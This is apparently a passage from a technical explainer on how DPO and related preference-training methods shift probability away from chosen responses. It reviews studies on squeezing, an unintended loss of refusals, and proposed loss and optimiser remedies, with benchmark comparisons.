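To see where the probability went in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked responses outside the pair: ChatGPT's rephrasings of both responses, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

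Under DPO, the probability of the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings, then the rephrasings of the chosen response, and finally the chosen response itself. The model had not trained on any of the rephrasings. This ordering fits the idea that pushing the probability of one response up or down pushes similar text in the same direction. The probability of unrelated responses also fell, much faster than during SFT at a similar learning rate. Similarity to the rejected response cannot easily explain that drop.

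Ren and Sutherland found that the missing probability went to the model's most likely next tokens. At each position in the chosen response, they took the most likely next token given the response up to that point, then summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen response by less, from −130 to −90.

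The top tokens may not form a coherent text, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the earlier top tokens. The measurement therefore shows that the model's predictions became sharper, but not which complete response it came to favour. For a response of 100 tokens, a change from −113 to −63 would raise the top token's typical probability from 0.32 to 0.53. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO, but they did not test this directly.

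More SFT before DPO made the effect stronger. In a comparison of no SFT, one epoch and ten epochs, the tracked responses lost probability faster during DPO after longer SFT. Longer SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes the rejected response less likely, and both changes raise the threshold in the inequality above.

### Why the source of the rejected response matters

An off-policy rejected response often contains tokens that the model finds very unlikely, like D in the example. A response the model wrote itself probably contains mostly likely tokens, like A. Pushing down likely tokens spreads probability over the alternatives instead of concentrating it on the top choice. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why on-policy pairs often work better. Their evidence comes from a small classifier with 50 outputs. They did not track on-policy DPO in language models because its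 responses change during training, which makes a fixed set of probe responses hard to interpret.

They did test the underlying idea by changing SFT. They trained one Qwen1.5-1.8B model on the chosen responses only, and another on both the chosen and the rejected responses, to make the rejected ones likely before DPO pushed them down. As expected, the second model's total for the top tokens dropped when DPO began, and its other tracked responses fell more slowly. The table shows how often two judges preferred the second model's answers to the first's.

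| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on rejected responses during SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. The size of the improvement varies by judge, and Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, from the comparison. They report that the modified procedure produced fewer of these, so the table may understate its benefit. The modified model was also trained on twice as many responses during SFT, which could account for some of the difference.

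*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, also attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. It argues that DPO's own damping factor, σ(−βh), is often too weak to control the gradient from these responses. At the start of training, this factor is ½ for every pair, however unlikely the rejected response is.

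### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

On-policy pairs do not prevent every harmful shift in probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* shows this in an experiment meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. Razin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always chosen over a non-refusal, and if both responses had the same label, the reward model PairRM decided between them. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

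On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The log-probability of the chosen responses also fell as the DPO loss went down. Some prompts that had initially produced two refusals produced harmful answers after training.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. The label on such a pair ranks the two refusals but doesn't indicate whether refusing is better than complying. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of others that the network represents similarly, including the chosen one. The main alternative to refusing an unsafe prompt is complying, so the lost probability can go to compliant responses. Breaking ties at random instead of with PairRM gave similar results, so PairRM's particular preferences do not explain the damage.

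The movement of the hidden embedding is another reason opposite answers can gain probability, as "Yes" did when models learned to prefer "No" to "Never". The embedding moves along the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings, and their shared negative meaning could largely cancel out in that difference. Razin and colleagues found that the difference often had a large component unrelated to the chosen token, and "Yes" may happen to align with that component.

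This account predicts that the lost probability goes to different outputs than the squeezing effect does. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified classifier, an output's current probability determines whether it gains. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the output's direction in the model's internal space also matters, so an initially unlikely answer can gain a great deal. As with the single-token theorems, the analyses differ because only Razin and colleagues' lets the hidden embedding move. For whole responses, Razin and colleagues consider it hard to predict in general which text will gain. They chose refusals partly because a judge can easily sort the outcomes into harmful and harmless.

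They then compared three remedies. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss prevented the fall in refusal rates. Training on "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, which consist of human-labelled responses from a variety of other models, also prevented it and made the chosen responses more likely. The third remedy, keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares.

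Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either group of same-type pairs alone also reduced refusals. A developer could therefore have used the judge's labels to find many of the useful pairs in this experiment without computing CHES. The comparison didn't include a filter based on those labels, so it doesn't show how much CHES adds to them. CHES would be more useful on datasets where no simple label identifies pairs of dissimilar responses.

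The off-policy gold pairs caused no displacement, while the models' own pairs caused a lot, which is the reverse of what one would expect if only the source of the data mattered. On-policy sampling makes training less likely to lower the probability of an already improbable response, but a model that usually refuses will often produce two similar refusals. A developer who samples pairs from the model needs to check that the two responses differ in the behavior that training is meant to change.

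### When a less likely chosen response is harmless

When a user asks a model to explain photosynthesis or plan a holiday, it can give many good answers, and moving probability from one to another does the user no harm. DPO and similar methods have improved general instruction following and benchmark scores in many models. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be benign in such settings and need no remedy. Lowering the chosen response's probability can even be optimal if that response is worse than what the model usually writes.

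In Ren and Sutherland's runs, one model improved despite displacement. After four epochs of DPO, the standard Qwen1.5-1.8B model beat its SFT starting point in 67.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64.1% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku, even though the log-probability of the chosen responses had fallen. These figures exclude degenerate answers, so they overstate the gain if DPO made such answers more common.

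In the model that had trained on both responses during SFT, the answers first improved and then got worse during DPO, while the chosen response was losing probability. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the answers after four epochs of DPO beat those after two epochs 68.5% of the time and those after six epochs 63.2% of the time. With Claude 3 Haiku as judge, the figures were 55.2% and 53.2%. Stopping training at the first sign of displacement would therefore have missed the best model.

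Shi and colleagues reported in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that a higher likelihood of the chosen response did not reliably mean better output. SFT raises this likelihood most directly, but the judges in Ren and Sutherland's experiment preferred the model after DPO.

One reason for the weak connection is that a model almost never writes the exact chosen response, so a fall in that response's log-probability from −140 to −160 affects users only if the responses the model does write also change. A large fall can still be a warning. In the T5 summarisation runs, both log-probabilities fell steeply as quality collapsed. To tell whether the change is harmful, a developer has to sample from the model and judge the samples, paying particular attention to behaviours with an obvious opposite, such as refusal.

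### Removing half of DPO's update

The squeezing effect describes a single training step that pushes an output's probability down. It is less clear whether it also explains a whole DPO run, because training also pushes the chosen response up throughout the run and the model keeps changing. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) examined the upward and downward pushes separately over complete runs.

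They split DPO's gradient into a positive part, which raises the chosen response, and a negative part, which lowers the rejected one. When training was over, they collected the final model's answers to a set of held-out prompts. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and computed

score = ⟨ ∇L_end, ∇L_part ⟩,

where L_end is the average negative log-probability of those final answers and L_part is the loss for one of the two parts. A positive score means that a small step on that part alone would make the final answers more likely. The method shows which part moves the model towards where it ends up, but not whether that is a good place to end up.

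As a check, Wang and colleagues first applied it to negative preference optimisation, a method that makes a model forget material solely by lowering the probability of responses. The score was positive at every checkpoint in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so lowering those probabilities did move the models steadily towards particular new answers. They also report that the gradients became less aligned over time in the 3-billion model.

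DPO behaved differently when Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. For held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect. For prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the positive part initially moved both models towards their final answers while the negative part opposed this movement, and the two parts switched roles later in training.

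Wang and colleagues conclude that the shift in probability from a single negative step need not have a stable influence over a DPO run. This doesn't contradict the one-step result, because squeezing moves probability to whichever output is most likely at the time, and that output can change before training ends. But it does limit how far the squeezing effect can explain a finished model.

Next they removed each part during the period when it opposed the final answers. In one set of runs, they trained without the negative part from the start, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In the other, they continued training from ordinary DPO checkpoints, at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, without the positive part. Both changes lowered win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. Wang and colleagues infer that each part usefully restrains the other.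 If so, pushing down rejected responses helps even early in training, when it works against the answers the model will eventually give.

One weakness of the ablation is that removing one part without rescaling the other also changes the size and balance of the update. The paper's own improved schedule makes the conclusion harder to interpret. It starts with only the positive part, at double weight, then shifts gradually to the negative part and can end with the negative part alone. For Qwen, the shift runs from step 100 to step 200, so the schedule resembles the two ablations joined by a transition. Yet it did better than ordinary DPO. Variants of this schedule won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons with Qwen's SFT starting point, against 72.1% for DPO. For Llama3-8B, they won 69.5% to 77.5%, against 67.1%. These win rates are not corrected for answer length. The results suggest that the order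 and relative strength of the two parts matter, but not that both must be present at every step.

Wang and colleagues also ran DPO on new pairs that Qwen3-1.7B sampled before each update. The trained model beat its SFT starting point in 62.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The two parts still exchanged roles much as they had with the fixed dataset, but the experiment did not measure whether on-policy sampling reduced squeezing.

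### Negative samples in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developers often use to train reasoning models, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. The difference, divided by the group's standard deviation, is the response's advantage. If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the correct response and lowers that of the other three.

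The policy has just written all four responses, so training should push down an almost impossible response less often than in off-policy DPO. Overlap between responses is still a problem, because an incorrect maths solution may share many correct steps with the correct one. In his 2025 thesis, Ren extends his analysis to GRPO and describes "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct responses gain too little probability or lose some. He traces this to tokens in incorrect responses that training penalises but should not. Identifying these tokens and reducing the penalty on them improved average scores on maths benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

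Wang and colleagues found a related opposition in both PPO and GRPO. The positive part consistently moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part moved it away. In PPO, the two nearly cancelled. They interpret the negative part as keeping the model exploring alternatives, but concede that their measurement does not show whether the model finds better ones. Ren treats some of the same opposition as unwanted interference with correct answers. Both interpretations fit the direction of the gradients.

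Changing the strength of the negative part could help to decide between them, but the results so far are inconsistent. For Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems, Wang and colleagues' tuning selected 90% of the normal strength. For Qwen3.5-9B on simulated retail conversations, it selected a strength that rises as the model solves more prompts on every attempt, up to a possible 180%. For Gemma4-E4B on function calling, it selected periodic weakening by at most 0.1%. They report better scores than ordinary GRPO in all three cases, but a 0.1% change is so small that the improvement on Gemma may well be chance variation between runs.

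Training on a model's own samples does not always produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own responses, using a teacher model's probabilities instead of rewards. In that single run, the negative part moved the model towards its final answers at every checkpoint they examined. The teacher's probabilities also indicate which alternatives to prefer, whereas a low reward only marks a response as worse than the others in its group.

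## Changes that constrain the individual probabilities

On-policy sampling and CHES filtering change the pairs a developer trains on. Most repairs that keep the same pairs change the loss, either by adding a condition on the individual probabilities or by making it lower the rejected response's probability less strongly. A few change the optimiser's step instead.

Below, u_w and u_l are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the reference policy, so h = u_w − u_l. In the pair used earlier to compare DPO, IPO and SLiC, the chosen log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 10, and the DPO loss at β = 0.1 had dropped from 0.693 to 0.474. This pair is a convenient test because a loss that protects the chosen response should have risen.

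### An SFT term and DPOP's penalty

The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, much as SLiC-HF does when its supervised target is the chosen response:

L = −log σ(βh) − α log π(y_w | x).

On the test pair, the DPO part falls by 0.219 and −log π(y_w | x) rises by 5, so the total loss rises if α is above 0.044.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that the result depends heavily on α. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, which they describe as common settings, the supervised term pushes on the chosen response more than ten times as hard as DPO's term does from the first step, and its share grows as DPO's push shrinks. They also plotted the loss for a reference policy that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the plot looked much like DPO's. At 1, the loss favoured giving the chosen response a high probability, and at 10 the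 supervised term dominated the loss.

To make the dynamics visible, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 600 pairs. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. With the SFT term at α = 1, the chosen response's probability approached 100% and the model moved far from the reference policy. A model trained with almost any supervised loss would memorise so few examples after 100 passes, so the run is weak evidence of what happens in a normal single epoch.

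Pal and colleagues' DPOP (2024) acts only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference value. As Cho and colleagues write it, the loss is

L_DPOP = −log σ( βh − λβ · max(0, −u_w) ).

With λ = 5, the loss on the test pair is 2.13, far above its starting value. When the chosen response's log-probability is below its reference value, its weight in the gradient is 1 + λ times the rejected response's. Above the reference value, the two weights are equal, as in DPO. But DPOP doesn't rule out a fall in the chosen response, because the penalty is inside the same sigmoid as the margin and a large enough fall in the rejected response can offset it. If λ is 5 and the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 5, the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693 once the rejected response's has fallen by 30, and it keeps decreasing if the rejected response falls further.

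In the 100-epoch run, DPOP raised the probability of the chosen response, and the policy stayed close to the reference. In a toy problem with four prompts and four responses per prompt, DPOP kept the chosen responses from losing probability, but for one prompt it barely raised the chosen response's probability. Some responses outside the preference pairs gained probability, as they did under DPO.

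### A constraint on the pair

Asadi and colleagues, who described the line of solutions that share the same loss, add the missing second equation. Their method, C-3DPO (later renamed C2-DPO), requires

φ(π(y_w | x)) + φ(π(y_l | x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w | x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l | x)),

where φ is any monotonic function. They prove that a policy meeting both this constraint and the target on the margin makes the chosen response more likely than before and the rejected one less likely.

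They tried two functions. With the logarithm, u_w + u_l must be zero, so the chosen log-probability rises by as much as the rejected one falls. A pair that starts at −140 and −145 and widens its margin by 10 must end at −135 and −150. With the identity function, the pair's total probability stays fixed, so the chosen response can gain only the probability that the rejected one loses. In the same pair, the rejected response starts with less than 1% of the chosen one's probability, so the chosen log-probability can rise by at most 0.007. Nearly all of the increase in margin must then come from a fall in the rejected log-probability.

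In training, a penalty replaces the exact constraint. For the logarithm, the loss is

L = −log σ(βh) + λ( u_w + u_l )².

The experiments used λ = 0.0002. At this setting, the penalty adds only 0.045 to the loss on the test pair, so the loss still falls, to 0.519. However, at β = 0.1 the penalty raises the ratio d_w/d_l for this pair from 1 to 1.38. If both responses have become more likely, it also pushes both probabilities down, which an SFT term never does.

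Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers to 200 held-out prompts with a DPO model's. The logarithmic version did better than the identity version. They report that it also beat DPOP, SPPO and Cal-DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a judge model grades. On Reddit summaries, the advantage over DPO appeared at higher sampling temperatures. They observed that raising the chosen response's probability does not always produce the best model, and that the best results usually came when the model put more probability on some answers outside the data.

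### Ties with every other response

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to a regulariser that DPO contains but applies to too few responses. For one pair, with d = βh, the loss splits into two parts:

−log σ(d) = −d/2 + ½[ −log σ(d) − log σ(−d) ].

The −d/2 term raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one with constant strength. The rest is the regulariser, which does not depend on which response won and is smallest when the two implicit rewards are equal. On the test pair, the −d/2 term is −0.25 and the regulariser is 0.724.

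If the regulariser covered every pair of possible responses, only the reference policy would minimise it. When it is computed only on labelled pairs, it doesn't change if the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same amount. The regulariser needs no labels, so it could also cover other responses, but there are too many to list. Guo and colleagues therefore treat all unlabelled responses to a prompt as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This requires no sampling and almost no extra computation.

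For preference pairs, one version of the method, PRO-P, amounts to DPO with invented comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. A parameter η sets how much weight the labelled responses carry. The ties give the loss a finite optimum when the labels are unanimous, whereas DPO's loss has none. For a single pair of long responses with β = 0.1 and η = ½, the optimum is u_w = 5.3 and u_l = −5.3. The hyper response has a probability of almost one under any realistic policy, so its implicit reward stays near zero, and each tie pulls the probability of one labelled response back towards its reference value. On the test pair, the loss rises from 0.866 to 0.887.

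The hyper response fixes the total probability of the unlabelled responses, but not how that probability is divided among them. If probability moves from unlabelled refusals to unlabelled harmful answers, this loss does not change.

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons at β = 0.1. Under DPO, answers grew much longer during training and the win rate fell, whereas under PRO-P both length and win rate stayed steady. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, trying the same range of β for every method, and the table gives each method's best results. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

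| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| PRO-P | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

Choosing the best β after seeing the scores inflates every method's results, but at least DPO got the same advantage as the others. The general method adds another sensitive setting, the regulariser's weight. In a test with single responses labelled good or bad, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good ones. Raising the weight from 2.5 to 17.5 then increased the win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%.

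### SLIME: an SFT term and a floor under the rejected response

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference policy and add up three terms. Write ℓ_w and ℓ_l for the average log-probability per token of each response, Δ for their difference and p_t for the probability of a rejected token. The loss is

L = −λ_w ℓ_w + λ_l · mean_t[ softplus( −log p_t − δ )^k ] + λ_d · max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ( −κ(Δ − m_s) ).

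The λ_w term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The middle term keeps the rejected response from becoming too unlikely. It uses softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u), a smooth version of max(0, u), so the penalty grows quickly when a rejected token becomes unlikely. The last term is a hinge that becomes zero at a margin of m_h, with a sigmoid factor that weakens it once Δ passes m_s.

With the default settings, this floor can train the model to make rejected tokens more likely. When Δ is zero and a rejected token's probability is below about 1.6%, the middle term pushes that probability up more strongly than the hinge pushes it down. Off-policy rejected responses often contain such tokens.

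Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback.

| Model | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

The Arena-Hard differences are about the size of the reported error, one to two points. Qwen3 had scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before any of this training. Removing the SFT term from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. Removing the floor lowered it to 5.74, so the familiar SFT term accounts for most of the gain. Afanasyev and Iov tried several values of SLIME's exponent k on the same benchmarks but ran DPO with a single β. They attribute SimPO's poor scores to chosen responses losing probability, but benchmark scores alone cannot establish that.

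### A weaker push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f, slightly below one:

L = −log σ( β( u_w − f·u_l ) ).

The method is similar to adding an SFT term. Since u_w − f·u_l equals f·h + (1 − f)·u_w, it applies DPO to a slightly smaller margin and adds a small reward for the chosen response's log-probability. The ratio d_w/d_l becomes 1/f. The table shows one step for the earlier gradient example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5.

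| f | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Yang and colleagues prove that, to first order, the chosen response gains relative to DPO in proportion to (1 − f) times the inner product of the two gradients, so it gains only where the inner product is positive. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. In the rest, pushing the rejected response down helps the chosen one, so weakening that push helps it less.

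Of the 16 settings of f tested, some constant and some changing during training, seven beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama-3-8B and three did with Qwen2-7B. A constant factor of 0.5 scored clearly lower than DPO with both models (6.12 against 6.51, and 6.15 against 6.88).

The most informative result is at f = 0.95, where perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 under DPO. For a 200-token response, that is a difference of about 290 in log-probability. MT-Bench scores did not improve at this setting, however. Llama scored 6.44, against 6.51 under DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 with both methods. Yang and colleagues report better win rates for factors close to one, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that makes such answers more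 likely. They compare DPO-Shift only with plain DPO.

Bounded DPO, the method Cho and colleagues propose, weakens the push as the rejected response falls. In the margin, it replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the model's and the reference policy's:

L_BDPO = −log σ( β[ u_w − log( λe^(u_l) + 1 − λ ) ] ).

With λ = ½, the logarithm cannot go below −0.69, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. Once that response is 20 times less likely than under the reference policy, its weight is about 5% of the chosen response's. After that, the model can lower the loss appreciably only by making the chosen response more likely. On the test pair, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.932.

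Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with one pair, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises above its starting value. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so an individual chosen response can still drop below half its reference probability.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* gives each pair its own factor and recomputes it throughout training:

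g = σ( α(s − τ) ), which takes the place of f in DPO-Shift's loss.

Here s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, with τ = 0.1 and α = 50. The factor g is 0.99 at s = 0.2 and 0.08 at s = 0.05, so the push on the rejected response fades where that response is already unlikely, which is where squeezing is strongest. The factor also lowers the margin inside the sigmoid, so DPO's push on the chosen response fades more slowly. If the rejected response in the test pair has 20 tokens, g is 0.22 and the loss rises to 0.845. A second version bases s on the least likely tenth of the tokens and, at its default settings, never reduces the push on the rejected response below 44% of its full strength.

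### Where the optimum lies

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.1 and all other responses together 0.7. With β = 1 and 80% of labellers preferring the chosen response, DPO requires only that it end up eight times as likely as the rejected one. The table gives the probabilities that minimise each modified loss, assuming the policy can represent any distribution. The last three rows give RLHF's optima for different qualities of the other responses.

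| Objective | Chosen | Rejected | All else |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.80 to 0.89, depending on α | 0.11 to 0.20 | 0 |
| DPOP | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.10 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = ½ | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C-3DPO, logarithm | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C-3DPO, identity | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| PRO-P, η = ½ | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| RLHF, all else as good as the rejected response | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
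| RLHF, all else as good as the chosen response | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| RLHF, all else with four times the chosen response's weight | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

All the modified losses except DPOP's have a single optimum here, so they remove the under-specification, but only by adding assumptions. With an SFT term, DPO-Shift or bounded DPO, raising both probabilities by the same factor always lowers the loss, and the optimum gives every other response zero probability. Both constraints in C-3DPO are rules about the pair, and PRO-P's ties are based on a guess that other responses are as good as either response in the pair. DPOP permits a range of optima because its penalty is zero whenever neither response's probability has fallen.

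None of these objectives uses information about responses outside the pair, so each gives the same result in all three RLHF cases. If those responses are much better than the pair, the chosen response's probability should fall from 0.2 to 0.07, yet every modified loss raises it. PRO-P with a single pair always does this. The ratios of new to old probability average one under the reference policy, and the chosen response has the largest ratio, so its ratio must exceed one. With several comparisons per prompt, the probability of a response that wins one and loses others can fall.

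Developers stop training long before these optima, and a small α or an f close to one pushes the model only weakly towards them. A mild setting can therefore offset an unwanted drift without concentrating all the probability on the pair. Too strong a setting can hurt performance, as the poor MT-Bench scores at f = 0.5 show.

### Comparisons on the same model and data

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with several losses. The IFEval columns show results after training on UltraFeedback. The GSM8K column shows results on school-level maths problems after training on a reasoning dataset.

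| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| SLiC | 25.7 | – | – |
| SPPO | 26.6 | – | – |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Each figure comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so an accuracy near 20% has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, almost as large as the gap between DPO and bounded DPO in the small model. Only the paper's own method came out ahead in every column. The SFT term helped on IFEval and hurt slightly on GSM8K, while DPOP beat DPO in the small model but not in the large one.

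*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares log-probabilities more directly, reporting their changes since SFT for Pythia-410M trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's comparisons. Cal-DPO adds squared terms to the DPO loss to pull the two responses' implicit rewards towards fixed targets of opposite sign.

| Loss | Change in margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
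| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but the probability of the chosen response fell under IPO and rose under Gate-DPO. The much larger drops in probability under DPO are harder to interpret, because DPO also widened the margin much further. Stopping it at a margin of 8.5 would have made the comparison fairer. DPO-Shift barely helped here, whereas the DPO-Shift paper reports a large drop in perplexity for bigger models.

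The size of the problem also varies: across four models and two datasets, DPO changed the chosen log-probability by between −11.9 and +1.1, with LLaMA-7B hardly affected on Anthropic's data. Gating raised it in all eight cases. For Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, gating turned a fall of 7.3 into a rise of 11.8, which is far more than preventing a fall requires and makes the chosen response over 100,000 times more likely than after SFT. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts, so the sampling error is about nine points.

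### Changing the optimiser's step

The gradient condition suggests a repair that needs no new term in the loss. Yuan and colleagues' normalised form of preference optimisation, proposed in 2024, divides each response's gradient by its length before subtracting, so the step is proportional to a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖. With ρ for the cosine between the gradients, the changes are

chosen: ‖a‖(1 − ρ), and rejected: −‖b‖(1 − ρ).

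In the example with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the cosine is 0.83. The chosen log-probability changes by +0.33 and the rejected one by −0.5, compared with −1 and −4 under plain DPO. To first order, the chosen log-probability rises and the rejected one falls unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. The closer their directions are, the smaller both changes become.

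The method requires the length of each response's gradient separately, whereas DPO computes only the difference between the gradients. Reward calibration approximates the same step with estimated lengths. Both methods change the path training takes but not which policies minimise the loss. They raise the probability of the chosen response whether or not it is better than what the model usually writes, although interference from other pairs in the batch can still lower it.

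A sparse token mask instead reduces the inner product by leaving most tokens out of the preference loss. In the example where the rejected response's three tokens have inner products of 4, 2 and −1 with the chosen gradient, masking the first token reduces the sum from 5 to 1. With ‖a‖² = 4, the chosen log-probability then changes by +3 instead of −1. Selecting the tokens is difficult because a mask can also remove the words that made the response worse. The token weights in GAW-PO are a gradual version of the same idea.

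Before each update, sharpness-aware minimisation takes a small step uphill, to where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. The 2026 work on this method in logit space uses it to counter the fall in the chosen response's probability under DPO. The four-token example of squeezing, in which training pushes down the unlikely token D, shows why it could help. An uphill step makes D more likely and A, the most likely token, less likely, so the gradient computed there raises A's logit less. With an uphill step of length one in the logits, A's probability ends at 0.78 instead of 0.80, and B's at 0.16 instead of 0.14. This weakens the squeezing but does not remove it, and the loss still has the same set of solutions.

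### Use in training recipes

Several widely used open models had been trained partly with DPO by 2024. Guo and colleagues cite Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mixtral. Of the repairs above, the SFT term has the clearest record of use at large scale. Cho and colleagues list the 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, among the works that added it to DPO. The SFT term is also the easiest to adopt, because training already computes the chosen response's log-probability. The newer methods have mostly been tested by their own inventors, on models of at most 13 billion parameters.
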